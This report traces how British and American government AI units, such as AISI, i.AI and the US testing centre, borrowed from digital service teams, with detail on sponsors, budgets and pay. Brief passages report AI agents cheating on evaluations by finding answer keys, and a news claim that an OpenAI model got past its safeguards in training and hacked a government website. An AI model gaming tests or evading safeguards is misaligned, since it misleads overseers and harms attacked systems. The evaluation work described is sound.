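# Startup-style AI units inside government and what they took from digital service teams

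## What digital service teams are and which AI units followed them

A digital service team is a small unit inside government whose engineers, designers and product managers, many hired from industry, build or repair public services themselves. Britain founded the best-known early one in 2011, and the United States set up two of its own in 2014. From 2023 both governments also created small teams of artificial intelligence (AI) specialists. Some help officials use AI, while others examine private companies' AI models for dangers.

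The founders of several AI teams borrowed the language of the technology industry. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a British team that studied the risks of the most advanced models, opened its first progress report by describing itself as "a start-up inside government". Its successor, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), still uses almost the same phrase at the top of its website. Digital service teams had already spent a decade trying to work like startups inside a civil service, so their methods are the natural comparison for the AI teams.

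### GDS, USDS and 18F

In 2010 British government departments ran hundreds of separate websites and bought most of their computer systems from large suppliers on long contracts. That year Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur who advised the government, recommended replacing the websites with a single site under a central team. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, founded the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011 to carry this out. In October 2012 GDS replaced the two main public information sites with GOV.UK. It then moved departments' own sites there and helped departments rebuild individual services, such as voter registration. Departments also needed GDS's approval for technology spending above a set sum.

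HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance marketplace, failed under its first visitors when it opened in October 2013. A small group of engineers, several from Silicon Valley companies, spent the autumn repairing it. President Obama launched the US Digital Service (USDS) the following summer, and Mikey Dickerson, a Google engineer from the repair group, became its first head. USDS sat in the Executive Office of the President and lent its people to agencies whose services were in trouble. By April 2024 it had over 200 technologists and support staff, according to *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a report to President Biden from the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, which ran his AI hiring drive. Some of them had moved on to AI by then, for instance helping the Department of Veterans Affairs with AI hiring and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) with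 three trials of generative AI.

USDS had a sister team, 18F, named after the corner of 18th and F Streets in Washington, where the General Services Administration (GSA) has its headquarters. GSA, which manages federal buildings and much federal purchasing, started 18F a few months before USDS opened. The two teams hired similar people, but 18F worked like a consultancy that agencies paid for help, while USDS could draw on White House backing. The Trump administration turned USDS into the US DOGE Service in January 2025 and closed 18F that March.

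### The digital service playbook

USDS published the Digital Services Playbook in 2014. GSA's *Using the U.S. Digital Service Playbook* lists its thirteen "plays", which run from understanding what people need to making work open by default. Several, such as choosing a modern technology stack and automating the testing, are advice on building a website well and matter little to a team that builds no public service. A writer on the World Bank's data blog compared the playbook with GDS's ten design principles and liked both for their clarity.

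The lower-case phrase "digital service playbook" refers more loosely to six working habits that these teams shared, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

- The team has a senior sponsor, a minister or president who takes its side when departments object. Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, did this for GDS. The USDS document has no real equivalent: its play on leadership asks for one accountable person on each project, which is a manager's job more than a patron's.
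- It hires outsiders on short terms. A USDS recruit signed up for a "tour of duty" of two years, which in most cases the service could renew for two more. Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026) credits USDS with pioneering the practice in the federal government.
- It works in small mixed teams, so that people with different skills settle a problem at one table instead of passing papers between offices. USDS might put an engineer, a designer and a specialist in government contracts next to an agency's own staff.
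- It releases early and keeps improving. GDS put a rough prototype of GOV.UK online in May 2011 and a fuller trial version early in 2012, months before the real site replaced anything.
- It pays attention to users, who may be citizens or other officials. The U.S. Digital Service made this the opening play of its document, with a checklist that has staff spend time early on with the people who will use the service.
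- It works in public. GDS staff blogged about their work as they went and published much of their code, and USDS put its playbook on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

These habits depend on one another. An engineer on a two-year tour has no time to wait for permission, so the sponsor has to remove obstacles. Publishing half-finished work is tolerable only if the team can fix it quickly. The habits also assume that a poor first version does little damage. That is reasonable for an online form that a few hundred people have tried, but much less safe when the system being tested might help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon.

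### Adoption units and oversight units

An adoption unit helps government use AI. One example is the UK Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), whose staff build AI tools for government departments. The users are civil servants, whom the builders can watch at work. If a tool gives bad answers, the builders can change it. Apart from the technology, this is close to what GDS and USDS already did, and most of the playbook applies easily.

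An oversight unit examines AI that companies have made. The main example is AISI, the British institute, which tests models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff cannot fix the faults they find in a model, and they cannot study an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. The user is also harder to identify. Ministers want to know about threats to the country, the developer wants to know what to fix, and the public, which bears the risk, may never see the results.

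The case for such a unit rests on independence. The Frontier AI Taskforce argued in 2023 that models could add to the threat of cyberattacks and biological weapons as they improve at writing software or modelling biology, and that someone neutral had to develop the tests so that companies would not be assessing themselves. But the Taskforce also needed those companies' cooperation. Its researchers relied on a promise of deep access to models, which the leading developers had made and the Prime Minister had announced. The Taskforce therefore depended on the consent of the companies it was meant to examine, a problem that a team building a government website did not quite have.

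These units test and advise but do not license, so "oversight" overstates their role. The US centre, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works through voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists other duties that one would not expect a regulator to have, including serving as industry's main point of contact in government and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

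A unit's work can also combine adoption and oversight. NIST has announced that the centre has an agreement with GSA to support the evaluation of AI when federal agencies buy it. Under that agreement, testers whose skill comes from examining companies' models help government adopt AI.

### Testing AI models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 would look ordinary now. These models are hard to test because they are general-purpose. Engineers can test a car's brakes for their one purpose, but the same AI model may draft letters and write attack software, and nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask of it.

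An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. To evaluate a capability, testers choose a harm that worries them, such as a break-in to a company's network, and turn it into tasks with a checkable result, such as reaching a particular file on a practice network. They give the model the tools an attacker would have, run the tasks many times, and compare its success rate with that of earlier models or human experts. To evaluate safeguards, they try to trick or pressure the model into helping, much as a malicious user would. In May 2024, AISI published results from both kinds of evaluation, covering models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, their ability to act as agents (to carry out tasks by themselves), and how well their safeguards worked.

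Scores can mislead. A model that finds the answer key has passed the test without showing the skill, and NIST has published research from the centre's staff on cheating of this kind by AI agents. Nor does a high score by a model working alone settle how much it would help a person. For that, researchers run uplift studies, which compare what people manage with the model's help and without it. The method is still young. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments on draft guidance, dates from 24 November 2026, and comments are open until February 2027. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is what American officials now write for AI.)

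Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, compares it to car crash testing but describes a difference. Federal researchers who crash cars share the data with the public and set national safety standards, whereas AI companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with the government.

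In May 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what the underlying model can do, which matters because safeguards can fail and a thief who copied the model could strip them out.

AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024. That year it published two evaluations conducted jointly with its American counterpart, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December.

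### The AI units, 2023 to December 2026

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. A foundation model is a large model that other developers adapt to many uses. In September the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce, to reflect its focus on the most advanced systems. It sat within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and was subject to the department's ordinary spending controls, but its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to both the Prime Minister and the department's Secretary of State. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

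The government also launched i.AI, an AI adoption unit, in the Cabinet Office in November 2023. The unit moved to DSIT in July 2024. In January 2025, according to the GOV.UK page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, it merged with two other bodies and the government's digital service team, GDS, to form an enlarged GDS.

In the United States, Homeland Security's leaders planned a 50-person AI Corps to spread the use of AI across the department, in work such as countering fentanyl trafficking. Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024) describes it as modelled on USDS. No other AI unit covered here has an openly stated model, and how much the others took from digital service teams is debatable. The corps reached 50 positions but has probably since closed. By March 2026, FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group* cited reports that the corps had disbanded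 and that the department had reassigned its remaining members. DHS did not answer the outlet's questions. The Secret Service, itself part of DHS, was by then recruiting a similar ten-person group.

The US centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and turned it more towards the commercial promise of AI, while keeping its work on safety and vulnerabilities (Nextgov, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, 2025). In late September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*). By 12 October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards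 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), very likely because of the order.

On 8 November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the centre had no permanent director, that the head of NIST was filling in, and that published research had halted. The draft guidance on uplift came out sixteen days later. The two are compatible, because members of Congress had been asking specifically about missing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, whereas the guidance advises on how to run a test. It is less clear who directs the work. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information that three senior officials would move there. The November story, which relied on two unnamed former officials, described only an informal request that the centre's officials report to a White House office.

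| Unit | Parent body | Job | Names | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Taskforce | DSIT | Build a government team able to evaluate frontier AI | Foundation Model Taskforce, April 2023; Frontier AI Taskforce, September 2023 | Became AISI in November 2023 |
| AISI | DSIT | Test companies' frontier models and research their risks | AI Safety Institute, November 2023; AI Security Institute, 14 February 2025 | Active, with over 100 technical staff |
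| i.AI | Cabinet Office; DSIT from July 2024 | Build AI tools for departments | Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, from November 2023 | Part of GDS since January 2025 |
| The US centre | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Test AI models for national security risks and write guidance | US AI Safety Institute, November 2023; CAISI, June 2025; CAISSI, by October 2026 | Active, under an acting director |
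| DHS AI Corps | Department of Homeland Security | Help the department to use AI | AI Corps, from 2024 | Reportedly disbanded by March 2026 |

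## Choosing a model, a sponsor and a home

The founders of a new unit have to decide early which existing body to copy, which politician will protect the unit, which department will house it and which official will answer for its money. When British ministers launched the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, they said publicly that they had modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought the country's COVID-19 vaccines. They did not mention GDS or any other digital service team.

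### The Vaccine Taskforce

Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wanted a vaccine team separate from the health department, and in the spring of 2020 the government set one up inside the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). Its first officials knew little about vaccine development and had few contacts in the industry. In May the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, chose Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who builds biotech companies, to chair the team.

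Bingham told the public inquiry into the pandemic that her conditions were a direct line to the Prime Minister, a place inside BEIS with rapid decisions, a dedicated budget, a six-month term and the right to approve all communications (*First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, 2025). Her letter of appointment largely granted them. She then brought in people from industry, while Nick Elliott, a director general with a military background, assembled the civil servants who kept the work legal and procedurally correct. By December 2020 the team had about 202 full-time equivalent staff, some 80 of them from outside the civil service, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). It had signed contracts with five companies for 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion.

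Moving that fast required changes to the spending rules. The Treasury raised the amount that BEIS could commit to a single investment without Treasury approval from £70 million to £150 million, and the Cabinet Office raised a similar limit on commercial deals from £10 million to £50 million. BEIS cut its own approval time for the larger proposals from about four weeks to between seven and nine days. Four ministers then considered those proposals together on one panel, though BEIS still had to write a full business case for each one. By 8 December the panel had met six times and approved every vaccine contract.

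Bingham set the strategy and reported to the Prime Minister, and she was not accountable to BEIS. A separate senior official was responsible for performance and reported to the BEIS accounting officer. An accounting officer is the civil servant, usually the head of a department, who answers personally to Parliament for how it spends public money. This split worked well enough to buy vaccines, but the senior official started in June and the National Audit Office found that the government had settled the details of the job only in November.

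The new taskforce repeated much of this arrangement in 2023. It was housed in a department, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, came from the investment world and reported to the Prime Minister. Like Bingham, Hogarth had a civil service counterpart who knew how government worked, Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or tools for making them safe, much as Bingham's firm had stopped trading vaccine shares. The government's June announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, promised the team "the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce.

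The Vaccine Taskforce was a customer with billions of pounds to spend, so companies had good reason to share internal information with it, whereas an AI testing team buys nothing from the companies it studies.

The mismatch arose because the Taskforce changed from something like an adoption unit to an oversight unit while its model stayed the same. In their April announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, UK ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. They wanted "sovereign" British capability and wide adoption as well as safety, so a purchasing team was a sensible model to copy. By June the government had put safety research first, in preparation for the autumn's international summit, and by September Hogarth was describing a team whose job was to evaluate risk.

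### Evidence of descent from digital service teams

The DHS AI Corps is the only AI unit explicitly described as descending from a digital service team. For the others, descent has to be inferred from shared methods and from people who moved between the teams.

The people involved can be traced back to Downing Street. In mid-2020, during the pandemic, the Prime Minister's office formed a data science team called 10DS. UKRI, the national research funder, advertised a year's placement with the team in its *Fellowship Opportunity Description* (2023), which gave the team's remit as "to radically improve the way in which key decisions are informed by data". In March 2021 the Prime Minister's office and GDS launched the No10 Innovation Fellowship, which brought technologists into departments for a year.

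The fellowship was modelled on the US Presidential Innovation Fellows, as the Government Digital Service's (GDS) *Introduction to the No.10 Fellowship Programme* (2021) and Trendall's *Downing Street fellowship hopes to lure 'top tech talent' to Whitehall* (2021) both report. The American programme began in 2012 and is linked to digital service teams because several of its fellows went on to start 18F. GDS may have known the programme partly by reputation, since its post conflates HealthCare.gov with Blue Button, a separate scheme that lets patients download their medical records.

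The first British round offered about ten posts at deputy director level, paying £85,000 on a twelve-month contract that departments could extend for another year. Twenty-six departments and agencies put in 46 bids for fellows, and five projects won. One, at the Ministry of Defence, applied deep reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and reward, to war-planning games. 10DS later took over the scheme and recruited all year round as the Prime Minister's priorities changed. The No10 Innovation Fellowship now offers "tours of duty" of six to twelve months and aims to get a candidate from first phone call to final interview in two to three weeks.

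Fellows then went into both of the British AI units. According to the No10 Innovation Fellowship's *Meet Our Fellows*, Alexander De Ville, formerly of the consultancy McKinsey, joined i.AI at its start and set up its systems for choosing projects and measuring their effect. Mohamed Ibrahim, a lecturer in spatial data science at Leeds, built prototypes there in days. The page also credits a cohort of fellows with leading "the world's first pre-deployment testing of a frontier AI model". This is a recruitment page, and the "first" can't be right as it stands, because the Frontier AI Taskforce had noted in September 2023 that ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on evaluating systems before release. The fellows may have led the first such test by a government. Even so, their work links AISI to a scheme that GDS helped to found.

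10DS also helped the Taskforce more directly, by working with its new researchers to give them the computing infrastructure they needed to start work such as adapting models and studying how they work inside. This meant the Taskforce didn't have to build its own before the summit. Ilott had also worked at the centre of government during the pandemic, running the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year.

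i.AI has a closer predecessor. In 2022 the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's Delivery Group set up a software team called the Incubator for Automation and Innovation, also abbreviated to i.AI. It used rapid prototyping to build small apps for civil servants, a registry of government evaluations and a tool that let citizens check whether they qualified for a scheme. The government presented the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence as new in November 2023, with a planned staff of 70. But it had the same initials, department and working method as the 2022 team, so it was very probably that team renamed.

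A senior sponsor and outside hires on short terms cannot show whether AISI drew on digital service teams or the Vaccine Taskforce, because both had them. Early release, attention to users and working in public are better evidence of digital service influence, since the Vaccine Taskforce negotiated secret contracts and had little use for them. i.AI released early and paid attention to users from the start, as its staff quickly built rough tools for officials who had asked for them. The Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI, partly fits this pattern. After eleven weeks it published a chatty progress report that named its recruits and asked readers to apply, which is close to how GDS staff used to blog. Its main product, the evaluation of companies' models, had no equivalent in either tradition.

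The US centre has the weakest claim to have drawn on digital service teams. Its clearest personal link is to Britain, through Paul Christiano, who sat on the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and was head of AI safety at the centre by July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that month that the centre should recruit people for "tours of duty", but borrowing a phrase from USDS is weak evidence of its influence.

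On this evidence, i.AI grew out of the digital service teams. AISI is connected to those teams through its staff, but its organisational structure is modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce's. The US centre developed separately, inside a scientific agency.

### Sponsors and accounting officers

Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State, which proved useful almost at once. Rishi Sunak stayed Prime Minister while the Secretary of State changed twice in 2023. Michelle Donelan held the post when the government funded the Taskforce in April, Chloe Smith was standing in when Hogarth was appointed in June, and Donelan was back by September.

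A sponsor does not need to give a unit much time. Bingham recalled little contact with Johnson beyond occasional text messages, and spoke to the Business Secretary most weekends instead. But she described the Prime Minister's personal support as consistent and strong, and departments presumably knew about it. Sunak did two things for the AI Taskforce that a junior minister could hardly have done. He secured and announced the leading developers' promise of access to their models, and he released Ilott, a senior member of his own staff, to run the unit.

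The permanent secretary of DSIT, its most senior civil servant, served as accounting officer. DSIT ministers answered to Parliament, and the Frontier AI Taskforce's spending went into the department's ordinary accounts under the usual Treasury controls. In September 2023 the Taskforce described itself as a start-up that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". That seems at odds with the promise in June that it would have the same delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce. The Vaccine Taskforce had also left its department's accounting officer in place, but the 2023 arrangement lacked the exceptions that the Treasury and Cabinet Office had made in 2020, which were higher spending limits and a fast route to approval.

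The Taskforce still had some real freedoms. Its chair came from outside the civil service and could go to the Prime Minister, and it had £100 million set aside before the chair was appointed. It could quickly sign up outside partners, including the security firm Trail of Bits and the research non-profit RAND, and it could put the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, on an advisory board with academic AI researchers. But it had no accounting officer or legal identity of its own, and it could not compel companies to do anything. Its staff were also subject to the normal rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs after leaving government, which matter a good deal to anyone who expects to return to an AI company.

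The missing exceptions probably did not hurt the AI Taskforce much. The Vaccine Taskforce was committing hundreds of millions of pounds to single contracts, whereas the AI Taskforce's whole budget was smaller than the Treasury's limit for one vaccine investment. Salaries, computing and modest research contracts rarely run into a limit of that kind. Pay and hiring rules were the more likely obstacle for a small team of specialists, and the Vaccine Taskforce's spending limits would not have helped with those.

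Ministers have since become more explicit about what copying the Vaccine Taskforce should involve. In April 2026 a peer asked whether the government still planned to set up teams on that model. In the written answer, published as the Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies* (2026), Baroness Anderson promised new taskforces "unique freedoms", including priority for their business cases and higher Treasury limits where appropriate, neither of which Hogarth's team had in writing.

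AISI inherited the Taskforce's place in the department, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a DSIT directorate. It is therefore unlike DSIT's separate public bodies, whose heads normally become accounting officers for their own organisations, according to the department's statement on its system of accounts (DSIT, 2026). AISI also has no line of its own in the main tables of the budget that DSIT puts to Parliament. The explanatory memorandum for 2026–27 (DSIT, 2026) places AI spending under a heading for the digital, broadcasting and media sectors, which also covers broadband and the communications regulator, Ofcom.

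A directorate is quick to create because it needs no Act of Parliament, board or separate payroll, but ministers can alter it just as quickly. This leaves AISI, which tests companies, only partly independent. The accounting arrangement separates it from the firms but not from the minister of the day.

### The centre, a department or a standards agency

i.AI started closer to power than the Taskforce did. The Cabinet Office works alongside the Prime Minister's staff and has dealings with every department, which suits a team whose customers are other departments. Requests from them came in a "deluge", according to the No10 Innovation Fellowship, and De Ville had presented to two ministers within a week of arriving. Ibrahim showed one project to more than 3,000 civil servants in his first weeks.

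The disadvantage of starting a unit at the centre of government is that the centre is repeatedly reorganised. The government moved i.AI to DSIT in July 2024 along with the Central Digital and Data Office, which set digital policy. The chair of a House of Commons committee opened a hearing on the change by saying it was meant to support plans for AI adoption. i.AI later merged into GDS. This did little harm to a unit focused on adoption, since GDS already had the engineers and government-wide services that i.AI's tools would need.

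The Biden administration instead put the US centre inside NIST, a measurement and standards laboratory. This made sense because NIST employs scientists, publishes methods that industry adopts voluntarily, and doesn't punish anyone, so a company can share an unreleased model with it without handing evidence to a regulator. Its experience with measurement also makes it a natural place to work out how to measure AI.

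However, it is a poor place from which to influence a president. The centre's head reports to the White House through the director of NIST and the Commerce Secretary. Commerce also exists mainly to promote economic growth. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a critical but sympathetic account from July 2026, reports that some in Congress worried this mission could conflict with testing models for danger, and had discussed moving the centre to the Departments of Energy, War or State. Energy has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while War has expertise in military use and State in diplomacy. But each also has its own purposes, and companies might be warier of sharing a model with the War Department than with a standards laboratory.

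AISI sits in DSIT, but its leaders have links to the Prime Minister and the security agencies that don't depend on the department. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ. A unit in an ordinary department can make up for that position if its leaders also hold a post near the top of government or already have the trust of the security agencies.

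### What the two governments spend

The figures for AISI look as if they conflict, mostly because officials quote them for different periods.

| Source of money | Amount | Period | What it comes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK launch funding, April 2023 | £100 million | None given | Start-up money for the Taskforce |
| AISI budget | £66 million | 2025–26 | One year |
| UK Spending Review, June 2025 | £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year |
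| UK Budget, October 2026 | £120 million extra | None given | On top of the £240 million |
| US appropriations | $10 million a year | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $30 million in all |
| US Technology Modernization Fund loan | $10 million | Two years | About $5 million a year |

The £100 million of 2023 was "initial" money with no end date, so any yearly figure taken from it would be guesswork. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) set out its research spending line by line, with £66 million for AISI in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. Those four years add up to the £240 million that the government had announced in June, so that sum was AISI's whole planned budget for the period, not an addition to the £66 million. It was part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan, and DSIT described its purpose as maintaining current operations. In cash, £60 million a year is about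 9 per cent less than the 2025–26 budget, and inflation would make the cut larger. The AI Security Institute still advertises "£66m in funding per financial year", which matches the 2025–26 figure.

The October 2026 money reversed the cut. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for AISI, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports the same award from the Budget a few days later. The Treasury didn't say how long the money would last, though it said a smaller grant to another institute would last three years. If AISI spends the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to about £100 million a year. Averaged over all four years of the Spending Review, its budget would be £90 million a year. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an Agence France-Presse report in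 The Straits Times, links the increase to recent security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. It also mentions an OpenAI model that got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website.

The American centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the year's total at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. Both figures are right, but only the appropriation is regular income, and a loan is an unusual way to pay scientists. Kratsios told the House science committee that the centre needed more money, and a bill to give it $20 million a year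 was before Congress.

Transformer also calculated that AISI had almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratio holds if AISI's £66 million is compared with the centre's $15 million, at roughly $1.33 to the pound. AISI had nearly nine times as much if only the centre's $10 million appropriation is counted, and a little over five times as much if AISI's planned £60 million is compared with the $15 million. These comparisons leave out AISI's priority access to publicly funded British computers worth more than £1.5 billion, which its budget does not include.

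### How a wrong home shows itself

The Vaccine Taskforce, an early example, sat in BEIS, which was a good home for buying vaccines but a poor one for giving them to people. One sign of this was that the people who had to use the taskforce's work were missing when others decided what it should be. Public Health England, which had long experience of immunisation programmes, complained in June 2020 that the senior boards lacked people who knew how to deliver vaccines. It and the health service did not get regular senior representation until September. The UK government's *Update on the Vaccine Taskforce* (2021) records that by March 2021 ministers had made the health department jointly responsible for the team, with its Secretary of State overseeing the whole programme.

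The US centre's testers have been absent from the decision that follows the test. When the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the centre's parent, the Commerce Department, formally made the decision. The centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer found that the real debate was among the President's advisers and several cabinet members, and that the test results apparently counted for little. Being part of the Commerce Department did not help the centre, because the decision was made at a higher level.

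Earlier, in April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as the centre's director. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Later in the year its officials received the informal request to report to a White House office. All this suggests that the centre had no sponsor and that its superiors wanted to control its work more than they wanted to protect it.

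NIST was not solely to blame. The White House's quarrel with Anthropic contributed to Burns's removal and would probably have affected him at any executive agency. AISI's greater influence may also owe more to its budget than to its place in government. And the centre kept testing frontier models through a change of president, so being in a quiet scientific agency may have protected it somewhat. But with more money alone, the centre's director would still not have been included when officials decided about Mythos. For that, the centre needed either a statutory role in the decision or someone close to the President who wanted to hear its results, and in 2026 it had neither.

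## Recruiting AI researchers into the British government

The Frontier AI Taskforce had money and a sponsor before it had a team that could test an AI model. When Ian Hogarth became chair in June 2023, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused a PhD in April after Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, recruited him. In May, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said that nobody in government could get AI right. The Taskforce quoted him in its first progress report and set out to prove him wrong.

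Eleven months after Hogarth's arrival, the unit had more than 30 technical staff, and by 2026 it had over 100. It personally persuaded some of them to join, shared others with universities and non-profits, and found the rest through job adverts. It paid them far less than they could have earned at the companies whose models it tests.

### The first recruits

Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring in July 2023 by talking to researchers themselves. One potential recruit told them that they might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety research team at Google DeepMind. Seven months later, Hogarth (2024) announced in the unit's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that Irving was joining as a research director. Other researchers had also been recruiting for the unit. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2023, Hogarth thanked people there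 who, without the Taskforce knowing, had been urging their contacts to join.

Professors could join without giving up their university posts. Yarin Gal, who ran a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and remained an associate professor. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research programme before the November summit. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had worked with DeepMind since its early days, became a research director in February 2024 and still leads his Oxford laboratory. This removed the largest risk for an academic, losing a permanent job. It also gave the unit well-known names to help recruit younger researchers, though it presumably got only part of each professor's week.

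Non-profits lent people too. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment to develop tests of how models affect society. Secondees normally keep their old jobs, so they can try government without risking their careers. The Taskforce also worked with outside organisations without employing their staff. It had 11 of these partners by the end of October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024. Heidy Khlaaf, who had run the safety evaluation of the code-writing model Codex at OpenAI, led the joint work at one partner, Trail of Bits.

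The advisory board brought in people whom no salary would have attracted. Only two of its seven initial members, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were AI researchers. Three came from national security, one was a family doctor, and the vice-chair was Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was also organising the summit for the Prime Minister. The board members gave advice and did not run tests, so they probably helped recruitment through their reputations. Bengio has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and his membership showed hesitant researchers that serious scientists thought the project worthwhile. The government kept Hogarth and the board when the Taskforce became AISI, according to its press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

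### Open adverts

Public adverts came slightly later. In October 2023 the Taskforce had an online form for expressions of interest and was advertising on LinkedIn for a senior research engineer and a senior software engineer. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reports that the software engineer would build tools for the team where nothing on the market was good enough.

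By January 2024 the new institute was advertising ten kinds of job on Civil Service Jobs, the government's recruitment site. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute* lists them. They included leaders for teams testing cyber misuse, loss of human control and safeguards, as well as a frontend developer, a user experience engineer and a head of engineering. AISI needed the last three because its researchers needed software to run tests and read the results. This was one way in which an oversight unit's hiring resembled that of a digital service team such as GDS.

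In May 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an office in San Francisco, partly to reach people who wouldn't move to London. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) promised jobs there soon. An AISI advert from September 2026 offers work in London or six other places in Britain and does not mention San Francisco.

Hiring had slowed by the autumn of 2026. In October the AI Security Institute's job board listed eight openings, at least four of which were general invitations to express interest. By November its *Careers* page listed no open technical roles, though its home page still described the unit as "scaling rapidly". The extra £120 million in the October Budget had evidently not yet led to more job adverts.

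### Pay and the technical allowance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a base salary plus an allowance. The base salaries look like those of ordinary civil service grades, and the allowance brings the total closer to what an AI specialist might accept. *Misuse Red Team*, an AISI advert for people who attack models' safeguards, lists five levels.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
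|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance is almost half of total pay. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so a promotion between them raises only the allowance. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, and AISI tells applicants that the split is simply civil service terminology.

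The government makes pension contributions of 28.97 per cent on the base salary and nothing on the allowance. Someone at Level 7 therefore gets about £21,600 a year in employer contributions, whereas the same percentage of the whole £145,000 would be about £42,000. The allowance lets AISI offer high pay without the full pension cost that normally comes with it.

AISI also needed an exception to the civil service pay framework for digital, data and technology staff, which already lets departments pay people such as web developers and data engineers more than generalists of the same grade. It hires its red team outside that framework because the jobs require expertise in frontier AI.

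Total pay has not kept rising, at least at the lowest level. In 2025 a Level 3 researcher also earned £65,000 to £75,000, on a base of £35,720, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. The next year, the base salary rose by £4,130 and the allowance fell by the same amount, which slightly improved the pension but left total pay unchanged.

When the AI Security Institute advertised for a Research Director in 2025, it gave £105,000 to £145,000 as the usual pay range for senior technical staff and offered to consider higher pay for that post.

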